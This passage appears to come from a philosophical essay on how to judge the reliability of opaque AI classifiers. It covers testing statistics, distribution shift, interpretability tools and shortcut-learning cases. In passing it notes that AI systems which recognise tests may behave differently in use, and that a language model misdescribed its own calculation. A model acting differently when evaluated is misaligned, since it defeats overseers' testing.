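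Sullivan compares a network that classifies photographs of skin with one that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Both are opaque, but dermatologists have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, and nothing comparable supports the relation between faces and sexual orientation. The first network can therefore contribute to understanding in a way that the second can't, at least until scientists find more evidence. Sullivan does require scientists to know something general about the model, such as roughly what it detects, but not how it carries out each step.

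She writes about understanding, but the idea applies easily to reliability. Durán rejected the classifier of criminal faces for a similar reason, namely that its high score had no support in criminology. The idea also helps explain why domain knowledge seemed sufficient in that case and insufficient in others.

Any classifier depends on a connection between the phenomenon and some cue, as when a disease changes how the lungs look, and on a second connection between that cue and the classifier's answer. Criminologists could reject Wu and Zhang's classifier because the first connection was missing, and no fact about the network could have supplied it. For classifiers A and B, the first connection holds, since radiologists know that the disease shows in the lungs. The second is in doubt because only A uses what the lungs show. Checking it requires some knowledge of the model, which radiology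 can't provide.

A judge may learn whether a classifier relies on a marker without looking inside it, by covering the marker and running the classifier again. Sullivan's account identifies what the judge has to find out, but leaves open whether such perturbations can reveal it or someone must examine the network itself.

Durán groups at least some of Sullivan's work with that of people who look for justification inside the algorithm, although he acknowledges its strong references to externalist approaches. This classification is debatable because much of the evidence she asks for comes from outside the algorithm, from sciences such as dermatology. His own theory also raises the question of what counts as inside, because his technical indicators include the choice of architecture, which looks like part of the system.

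Durán says that the rival theory, transparency, justifies belief in an output by showing the path through the algorithm that led to it. This suggests that the architecture can be an external indicator. Someone who knows that BenevolentAI uses best-first search, and that this method has worked well elsewhere, can use the method's record as a reason to trust the system without knowing how it arrived at baricitinib.

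If Durán draws the line there, he can accept any amount of knowledge of construction, and those who want partial knowledge disagree with him only when they ask for some knowledge of mechanism. He also mentions an intermediate view, which he finds in Carlos Zednik's work, that transparency covers both the structures inside an algorithm and the patterns in the world that they track. Durán accepts that reasons based on both would be partly internal and partly external. Knowing that B tracks a ward marker would be such a reason.

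### Who has to know, and how much

Schmidt and Blatt defend a version of the intermediate position within computational reliabilism. They call the theory a hybrid because it combines the external fact that a process is reliable with reasons a person can give for thinking so. In their view, those reasons must include something about the system's inner workings.

They also think that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the wrong thing. A person forms a belief by reading and interpreting an output, so the process that has to be reliable includes the person. In their example, a robot draws a map of radiation in a building. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer in a laboratory where the contamination has another form. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays, and the map doesn't show this. Good training could teach officers about both limits.

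Giving users more information about individual outputs has had mixed results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, which Durán co-wrote, cites an analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did not do better than the person or the system alone, and adding explanations or confidence scores did not reliably help. So even a correct explanation can fail to make the user's beliefs more reliable.

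Schmidt and Blatt hold that how reliable the process has to be depends on what is at stake. They use a familiar example from epistemology, in which a driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, remembering that the bank is usually open then. Many people would say that the driver knows the bank will be open if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but ought to check if it would mean disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether practical consequences can affect what someone knows, but the consequences clearly affect what the person should do, and that is enough for the argument about the robot.

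A simple calculation shows how much difference the stakes can make. Let *p* be the probability that the map is wrong when it shows a room as safe, *L* the loss if officers then enter a dangerous room, and *c* the cost of waiting for a second measurement that would settle the matter. Entering at once makes sense only if

*pL* < *c*, or *p* < *c*/*L*

If the loss would be 1,000 times the harm done by waiting, the map must be wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 of the rooms it shows as safe. If the loss would be only ten times as great, an error rate just under 10 per cent would be low enough. The same map could be reliable enough for planning a training exercise but far too unreliable for a real emergency. Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes call for more elaborate reasons, so the amount of insight a judge needs may also vary with the stakes.

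Most people can't supply such reasons themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt rely on certifiers. They think that in liberal democracies, where free speech allows the public to expose misconduct, people may trust these institutions in most cases. The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document listing the crucial design choices, the system's main elements and how they interact, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. Following Alvarado, Schmidt and Blatt hold that such information is essential for getting an idea of the sources and nature of possible errors. They also want certifiers to use external methods, including something like clinical trials, but acknowledge that effort spent on one kind of evidence may leave less for the other.

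A construction model would have helped with several of the earlier cases. A certifier could have learned from it that Wu and Zhang took their two groups of photographs from different sources, or that the pneumonia data came from patients whom hospitals had already treated according to their apparent risk. With the steel caliper, a certifier can even use such knowledge to identify the conditions in which the instrument will give wrong readings.

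Classifiers A and B have the same data, objective and architecture, so honest developers would write the same construction model for both, and it would not help a certifier tell them apart. A certifier who read it might notice that every image came from one hospital and insist on a trial at another, which would be useful. But the document could mention the marker only if the developers had already thought of it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore make a good case that assessors need knowledge of construction, which Durán can accept. Showing that assessors also need knowledge of mechanism would require a case in which neither the construction model nor the tests it suggests would be enough.

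The invisible scanner pattern is close to such a case, because the certifier could not learn from a trial with other scanners which of the remaining hospitals could use B. A method for seeing what the network responds to could help the certifier find out, if the certifier had reason to believe the results.

### Whether tools for looking inside can be trusted

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, argue that tools for explaining opaque algorithms only move the problem to another program. People usually explain such an algorithm with a second program, an interpretable predictor. But this program may be biased, may overlook an important part of the algorithm, or may favour the company that supplied it. Someone could check it for these faults with a third program, but the third would then need checking too. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress.

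They see two ways to end the chain of programs. People can continue until they reach a program simple enough to check by hand, or they can stop earlier and trust the last tool without checking it. The first option is impractical, and it also requires showing that each program passes its justification on to the next. If each of three programs had a 90 per cent chance of describing its target correctly, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. People who choose the second option give up the claim that transparency provides the justification.

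The argument is not decisive, because people can check an explanation tool by testing it on models they already understand, without having to explain the tool itself. The developers of A and B could train a third network on images they had labelled solely according to a marker, and see whether the tool points to the marker. If it does so repeatedly, with many kinds of cue, they have a reason to trust it on B. Regnault and his successors judged thermometers in much the same way, by checking how they performed.

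On this reply, trust in the tool rests on reliability indicators, which is a partial concession to computational reliabilists. But step 3 still counts against them, because a judge can learn what the model computes by using a tool whose reliability rests on tests.

Some explanation tools use hardly any information about a model's internal workings. Qualitative Input Influence, which Durán and Pozzi describe, varies a model's inputs to measure how much each one affects an output. Its developers applied it to a program that predicts whether people have a low income. The program gave that label to a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, although he had 14,000 dollars in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above 10,000 dollars had low incomes. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his origin, which one might have suspected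 was the reason. This partial knowledge is useful, but it comes from varying the inputs, so a computational reliabilist could use it without changing the theory.

For images, the most popular tools are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on the learned parameters should have changed. Some methods passed, but guided backpropagation and a related method kept producing nearly the same maps after the upper layers had become random. Their maps looked convincing because they picked out the edges of objects, much as an ordinary edge detector would.

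A radiologist shown such a map for classifier B might see the outline of the lungs and wrongly conclude that the classifier was examining them. The experiment showed that people can't judge an explanation by how sensible it looks, though it did not discredit every saliency method and tested for only one kind of failure. Duede cites the experiment as one reason for thinking that these methods lack principles for determining when they are reliable.

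Researchers have since moved from highlighting inputs to describing what happens inside a network. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as passages about a certain city. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the idea behind Adebayo's test to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they report that features from models with random parameters scored about as well on an automated measure of interpretability as features from trained models.

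Even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, which may explain part of this result. A clear label alone does not establish that the model has learned or uses a feature, though the result does not show that the features in trained models are wrong.

A better check is to change the feature and see what happens to the output, much as Hacking's biologist does with the needle. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active as the model produced the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and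 then observed it.

In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in a substitute model that approximates the original, and they wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the original model's explanations of its own workings could be wrong. The model added two numbers by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

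A tool can also be much better for confirming what researchers already suspect than for discovering something new. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compared methods for finding where a network represents a given quantity. The most successful method was one researchers had trained to find that quantity. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers can collect without deciding in advance what to look for, did no better than individual neurons. These results cover a few tasks and fairly small language models, and later methods may do better.

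For classifier B, this would mean that a certifier who suspected the ward marker could probably find out whether the network represents it. But the same certifier could have covered the marker and checked whether the output changed, all in an afternoon. Looking inside would help most when nobody suspects a problem, as with the faint scanner pattern, but the certifier would then have to rely on the methods that did worse in this comparison. People did find patterns in the pneumonia model that nobody had been looking for, but its developers had built it to be readable, so nobody needed a second program to find out what it had learned.

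## What testing alone can establish

A certifier who can't see what a network represents, or doesn't trust the tools for finding out, still has test results as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how the testers chose their cases.

### Random samples from the conditions of use

Suppose a hospital picks 2,000 cases at random from all those on which it uses a classifier. Experts establish the right answer for each, and the classifier gets 1,900 right. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how misleading this result can be. Let *p* be the classifier's true accuracy, *p̂* its accuracy in the sample, *n* the number of cases and ε a margin of error. Then

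P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*)

For 2,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 0.030, so the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true accuracy is between 92 and 98 per cent. This means that at most 5 per cent of the samples the hospital might have drawn would give a range that misses the true accuracy. A finer calculation, which uses the fact that the accuracy is close to 95 per cent, gives a margin of about one percentage point for the same sample size. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any accuracy.

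No term in the formula describes the model, so the margin is the same for a simple equation, a network with a trillion parameters or a person guessing. This refutes the strong version of the objection, that every judgement of reliability requires insight into how the model works.

The guarantee has conditions, but most of them concern the test. The cases must be independent. If the 2,000 images show only 500 patients, they may be no more informative than 500 independent images, in which case the margin doubles to about 6 points. The testers must also choose a model before they see the results. If they try 100 models on the same cases and keep the best, the margin has to hold for all 100 at once, which widens it to 4.6 points. The experts' answers must be right. Finally, the model must behave the same way in the test as in use, and systems that recognise tests may not.

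Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error guarantees a model's performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so a patient from an unusual group can't conclude that the classifier is right about people like them 95 per cent of the time.

### Errors too rare to show up

The same reasoning limits what testers can learn about the rare but serious errors that worried Humphreys. If a model fails in a share *r* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 3,000 cases would contain no failure about 5 per cent of the time. Testers who see no failure in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For *n* cases without a failure, this upper limit is roughly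 3/*n*.

| Random cases tested | Margin on accuracy (points) | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.015% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.0001% |

A rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. A hospital that reads 100,000 images a year could have 100 serious failures. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million cases without a failure, and experts would have to check them all. Similarly, a sample can only bound the share of inputs for which a model exceeds Humphreys' limit δ.

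Knowing where failures are likely would greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose all of a classifier's serious failures involve patients with metal implants, who make up 1 per cent of cases. If 3,000 tests on such patients produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent among them and below 0.001 per cent overall. Random testing would need 300,000 cases to establish the same overall limit. But the smaller test is enough only if serious failures don't happen in other patients. A radiologist may have good reason to expect trouble with implants, but can hardly rule out trouble elsewhere without knowing something about the classifier.

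### When the mix of cases changes

A random sample from this year's patients supports a conclusion about next year's only if the two populations are alike. If they contain the same groups in different proportions, there is a simple correction:

accuracy in use = sum over groups of (share of cases × accuracy on that group)

Suppose a classifier is right about 98 per cent of the patients in a group that makes up 90 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of the patients in a group that makes up the other 10 per cent. Its overall accuracy is

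0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

At another hospital, where the two groups are equally large, it is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68% = 83%

The second hospital can predict this without testing the classifier on its own patients. But it needs the accuracy for each group, not just the original 95 per cent. It also has to assume the classifier does as well on each group as it did at the first hospital.

Measuring accuracy for each group takes many more cases. Of 2,000 random cases, only about 200 come from the smaller group, so the margin of error on its 68 per cent is almost 10 points. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients, the sample would contain about 20 cases and the margin would be 30 points. Testers can deliberately collect more cases from a small group, but only if they have thought of that group. They can't try every possible grouping, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient and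 an image define more than a million groups.

Sometimes the relevant groups are easy to guess. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports the accuracy of programs that detect fake news on Chinese social media, broken down by topic. One program averaged 88.65 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy ranged from 97.37 per cent on military news to 75 per cent on science. The average would have badly misled someone who wanted to check science stories. Because the data came with topic labels, finding this variation took no insight into the program. There would be no such label for a faint scanner pattern that nobody had noticed.

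Another guarantee doesn't require knowing the groups. Miller and colleagues recall a classical result that a model's accuracies on two populations differ by no more than the distance between the populations. One such distance is the largest difference, over all sets of cases, between a set's probability in one population and its probability in the other. If 95 per cent of next month's cases come from the same population as before and the rest are new in some unknown way, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95 per cent on the old population will still get at least 0.95 × 95 per cent, or about 90 per cent, right. This supports a judge who expects a classifier to keep working in a hospital where little has changed, whatever the classifier depends on.

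The guarantee quickly becomes useless as the populations diverge. When the two groups in the example go from 90 and 10 per cent to equal shares, the distance is 0.4, so the result guarantees only that the accuracy stays above 55 per cent. At a hospital whose scanners leave a distinctive pattern on every image, the distance is 1, so the result guarantees nothing about accuracy, whether the pattern is harmless or ruins the model's predictions.

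### The range over which to measure reliability

The figures of 98, 68, 95 and 83 per cent are all correct, but for different descriptions of the process. One is the reliability of believing the classifier about patients in the larger group, and another is the reliability of believing it about anyone at the first hospital. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman turned the problem of choosing a description, which epistemologists call the generality problem, into one of the main objections to reliabilism.

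Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, illustrates the generality problem with Jones, who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. Only a type of process can be reliable or unreliable, and this single episode belongs to many types. Reading the local newspaper is probably a reliable way of forming beliefs, but reading any text whatever probably isn't reliable enough for knowledge. As Goldman saw, a type that contains only this episode is no help.

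Conee and Feldman want a general rule for picking the type that fits reasonable judgements about which beliefs are justified and doesn't bring in ideas foreign to reliabilism. Others have suggested using everyday categories, the natural kinds of psychology, or whatever type the conversational context makes relevant. Conee and Feldman found that each suggestion left several types to choose from, and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Olsson is more optimistic. He cites work in cognitive psychology which suggests that people largely agree on how to classify belief-forming processes, though he thinks more experiments are needed.

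Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so his account considers what would happen in other circumstances. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, shows that the problem comes back for theories of this kind. Lizzie learns from her trustworthy roommate that it is raining. She could easily have consulted a weather app instead, and the app has a fault that makes it show last week's rain. To exclude the app, a theory has to count only the method she actually used. That method could be described as trusting testimony or as trusting this roommate about weather the roommate has just seen, and the first description brings in other people, who may be less trustworthy.

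Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies the problem to people who simply believe what an AI system tells them. He argues that almost every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, which an image classifier will still label. It can also misclassify realistic pictures. In one study he cites, a network recognised vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified 97 per cent of their possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people surely can form justified beliefs with the help of such systems, so Buijsman concludes that reliability must be measured over a smaller range.

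Buijsman rejects reaching this result by defining the type of process more narrowly. Most accounts classify processes by what goes on in the believer's mind, which doesn't allow a narrower type here because the user always reads the output and believes it. One account does allow it, by dividing processes according to any factor that makes a statistical difference to their success, but then the division never stops. For example, adding two numbers is an unreliable way to multiply them, but 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. If the type can be narrowed to fit the successes, adding becomes a perfectly reliable way to multiply 2 by 2. Narrowing an algorithm's range of application after every failure has the same defect.

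Buijsman's own proposal restricts the range of cases in two ways. They should be cases in which the system gives, or ought to give, a similar answer, because a network may be good at recognising teapots and bad at recognising printers. Their inputs should also be similar to the actual one. His example is software that judged people's gender from photographs of their faces and was about 99 per cent accurate for white men but only 65.3 per cent accurate for the group on which it did worst. A user could be justified in believing its answer about a white man's photograph, but not its answer about a photograph from that group. He adds that the success must not be an accident, but leaves explaining this condition to later work.

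The proposal explains well why one overall score can't settle whether a belief is justified, but it depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Buijsman mentions a formula that adds up the differences between two inputs, such as differences between their pixels. By that measure, two X-rays that differ only in a small marker are nearly identical, while two pictures of the same patient in slightly different positions can be very different. For classifier B, which relies on the ward marker, only the difference in the marker matters.

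Buijsman himself uses a different standard in one of his examples. Some young birds recognise their parents by a red spot on the beak. He says we shouldn't test this ability with spots of other colours, "since it's precisely the red that the belief-forming process uses". So what the process depends on helps to fix the range, which is close to step 2 of the objection. He also appeals to plausibility, since beaks vary in shape but are unlikely to have a green spot. Judging that takes knowledge of birds. An observer could learn that the young birds rely on red, and that green spots are unlikely, by watching birds and experimenting with them, without studying their brains.

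Developers have built many methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, which could save users from having to define the boundary of the range themselves. However, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that most of these methods behave inconsistently across datasets, so users would need to know when to trust the flags.

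### Equal scores, different models

Classifiers with the same score, like the two in the example, also occur in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, the records favoured a misleading pattern, so any accurate model would have learned it. An underspecified procedure could have produced a model that works elsewhere, but the test gives no reason to prefer that model to the others.

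The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is how long they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and this difference is all that can be estimated from the data. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. A β of 0.4 with a *D* of 5 days fits perfectly, and so does a β of 0.25 with a *D* of 20 days. But about 15 per cent of the population are infected at the peak in the first case, and about 48 per cent in the second. More counts of early infections barely help to tell the two apart. Doctors can do so by measuring how long patients stay infectious, and D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists do rely on such outside knowledge.

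Researchers trained the same neural network fifty times to classify photographs, changing only the random numbers at the start. All fifty networks scored close to 75.9 per cent on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, their average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The usual score was almost no help in predicting which networks would do best on the pixelated versions.

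The medical results are similar but less striking. The performance of ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one. The performance of ten networks for skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall, though chance could explain the difference for most types. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin analysis exploratory.

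These experiments show that knowing how a model was built is not always enough to judge its reliability, since the networks in each group behaved differently despite having the same data, objective and architecture. The experiments don't show that anyone had to examine the networks' internals, because D'Amour and colleagues found the differences with stress tests, such as changing the camera or comparing skin types. They chose these tests because they knew where doctors would use the models. They recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that an application requires.

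### From familiar data to new data

Soon afterwards, a large experiment suggested that ordinary test scores were more informative than this. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data from the same source as the training examples with their accuracy on new data from another source. Most models did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on suitably scaled axes, the results lay close to a straight line. Among 1,060 models tested on a set of small photographs and a newly collected imitation of it, accuracy on the original set accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the imitation. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4 per cent.

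The pattern held for very different kinds of model, which is encouraging for judging models from outside. It was weaker in some realistic cases. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, accuracy on photographs from familiar places explained only 53.6 per cent of the variation in accuracy among models that had no earlier training on other photographs. The clearest exception was detecting tumours in tissue slides. Models that were 95 per cent accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent at a new hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently.

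Even a line that fits perfectly has limited use. Someone must first test many models on labelled data from the new source to draw it. They can then use it to predict how another model will do on that source, but not how any model will do at the next hospital.

The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can fail or even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that mislabelled training data together with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy it. In their experiments with handwritten digits and satellite images, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data once enough labels were wrong. With the satellite images, stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual relation.

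Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, re-examined data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar images also seemed to have higher accuracy on new ones. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new images had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect line. They then searched for a subset of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On 55,000 of the roughly 71,000 new images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on this subset.

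Both correlations can be true because overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the images. Suppose one model is 1 percentage point less accurate than another on 77 per cent of the images but 10 points more accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 1.5 points higher, although most patients are worse off. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data, depending on the dataset.

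Salaudeen and colleagues searched thousands of images for a subset where the correlation reverses, and such a search might always find one. To guard against this, they chose the subset with some models and measured the correlation on others. Picking the images that most models got wrong did not produce the reversal. In a collection of drawings and photographs of objects, they found it only in a small subset, so their method does not produce large reversals everywhere.

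The subsets are less helpful for deciding where to use a model. The models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, but 68 per cent of the subset had the label for one such condition, compared with 61 per cent of all the new images, and a hospital could not identify the problem cases from that difference. Salaudeen and colleagues needed no insight into the models, only a record of which images each one got right. That record required correct answers for the new images, which a hospital lacks before it has tried a model.

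What a test can show also depends on the choice of new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular datasets for such comparisons don't include the changes that would make shortcuts fail, so a good result on them doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts. It recommends data from before and after a real upheaval, such as a pandemic. Testers then don't have to guess which shortcut the model relies on, but the upheaval still has to disrupt that shortcut.

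Testers who lack the correct answers can still compare models with one another, as Regnault did with thermometers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 between agreement among models and their accuracy on two shifted image datasets. The correlations were high even though the models' confidence had become a poor guide to accuracy. This is strong evidence for a method that uses only outputs, but the method can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

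Measurements taken inside a network have given mixed results. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, compared older and newer versions of 20 published image networks. The newer version was always more accurate on familiar images, but choosing it for that reason picked the better version for nine other image datasets only 37.22 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Choosing by a measure of how the networks internally arrange images of the same kind of object picked the better version 73.02 per cent of the time.

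That is an impressive difference, although Chou and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network on the new data, which a hospital would not do with a finished product. Their measures are also an odd kind of inside knowledge, because they don't claim to know what the networks compute. They compare the measures to medical markers, which can warn of a disease without explaining it. In language models, by contrast, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that performance on familiar text predicts performance on new text better than such geometric measures do.

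Sometimes a simple fact about how a model was built, such as its size, is more informative than its test score. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight models of different sizes were almost equally good, with the best assigning people's actual choices, on average, about 3 per cent more probability than the worst. On eighteen new experiments, the gap was about 28 per cent, and the largest model in each family did best. Someone who knew the models' sizes could therefore have chosen a better model for the new experiments than someone who saw only the scores on familiar ones. Oh and Gobet still describe estimates from these models as unvalidated outside the kinds of experiment used in training.

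It is hard to tell which test cases are new to a large commercial model. *OODBench* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the training data of closed models and so can't check directly. Broad training data has not removed shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected cases in which misleading cues cause large vision-language models to make mistakes. In mid-2025, the best model it tested got 37.9 per cent of them right, though later models may do better. The paper also notes that earlier remedies for shortcuts usually require knowing the shortcut beforehand.

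### Which version of the objection the mathematics supports

Suppose testers have sampled from some of the conditions in which people will use a model but not from the rest. Let *s* be the share of use that falls under the tested conditions, *a* the accuracy there and *u* the accuracy elsewhere. Then

accuracy in use = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*

Testing can measure a model's accuracy under the tested conditions as precisely as anyone likes, but its accuracy under other conditions could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the model is 95 per cent accurate under the tested conditions, and those conditions make up 70 per cent of its use, its overall accuracy in use could be anywhere from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent. Further tests under the same conditions will not narrow that range.

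So the mathematics refutes the strong version of the objection but supports part of the moderate one, that judgements about untested conditions need something besides the test results. That something can be an assumption about the world rather than insight into how the model works. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method in which researchers draw a diagram of which causes may differ between two settings, then search for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error that the diagram allows. Drawing the diagram takes domain knowledge, and the guarantee on worst-case error no longer holds if the diagram is wrong.

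Testers can also take a new sample after conditions change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends something similar for language models, whose users keep bringing new goals and ways of interacting. It compares the task to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed classifier once. A hospital whose experts check 200 random cases a month would probably notice a fall from 95 to 83 per cent within a month or two, whatever caused it, but patients treated in the meantime would be exposed to the additional errors.

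Insight into how a model works becomes indispensable only in a narrower situation. Suppose two models were built the same way and give the same answers in every test anyone has run, including every perturbation, but would give different answers under untried conditions. Knowledge of the phenomenon or of how the models were built can't distinguish them, because they share both. If nobody can sample or imitate the new conditions, only knowledge of what each model computes could show which one to trust. Even then, someone would have to know how the cues the models rely on will behave under those conditions.

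Testers can often avoid this situation by imitating the new conditions, for example by adding another scanner's noise to existing images. But they have to decide which features to imitate. If they leave out a feature that a model depends on, both models will pass, and the testers will wrongly believe they have covered the new conditions.

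## How hidden failures of scientific and medical models were found

Testers do sometimes think of the feature a model depends on, and published cases record how. In four well-documented cases, researchers studied a fault that ordinary test scores had missed or would have missed. They had to notice that something was wrong, work out the cause and look for a remedy. Each task might require knowledge of the phenomenon, of how developers built the model, or of what it computes.

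### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. It would have scored nearly perfectly on held-out photographs chosen in the same way as the training set.

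The judges were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the questions again.

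The explanations came from a program called LIME. It makes many altered versions of a picture, records how the classifier's answers change, and marks the parts of the picture that affected those answers most. After seeing these explanations, 25 of the 27 students named the snow as a likely cue, up from 12, and 3 still trusted the classifier, down from 10.

The 12 students who had already thought of the snow worked it out from the model's answers alone, helped by Ribeiro and colleagues' choice of two mistakes that pointed to it. LIME made the cause obvious to nearly everyone else, but like Qualitative Input Influence it works by varying a model's inputs, so a computational reliabilist could use it too.

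The study was small, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. Every student judged a bad classifier, so the study also didn't test whether explanations would lower trust in a good one.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that question. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the raw posts, in which author names and other header information accidentally revealed the subject. The other learned from posts with many of these cues removed. The classifier trained on raw posts was right about 94.0 per cent of held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent of 1,638 web pages on the same subjects. The other was right about 88.6 per cent of held-out posts and 69.0 per cent of the web pages, so anyone who relied on the held-out scores would have chosen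 the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

People recruited online, with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning, were good at choosing the better classifier once they saw which words each one relied on. Others improved the worse classifier by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant to religion, in three rounds of less than four minutes each. In an earlier study, people who looked at many mistakes on the same posts, without explanations, had not noticed the problem. Ordinary knowledge of the subject was therefore enough to recognise and reduce the fault, but only after people had learned which words the classifier used.

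Later work, such as Adebayo and colleagues' tests of saliency maps, suggested that explanations that highlight parts of a picture are less dependable than they had seemed. A highlighted patch of snow is only a reason to suspect that the model relies on the snow, and someone still has to change the snow and see whether the model's output changes.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that the training X-rays of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

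To find out whether this mattered, they trained networks of the same kind on similar data. The positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

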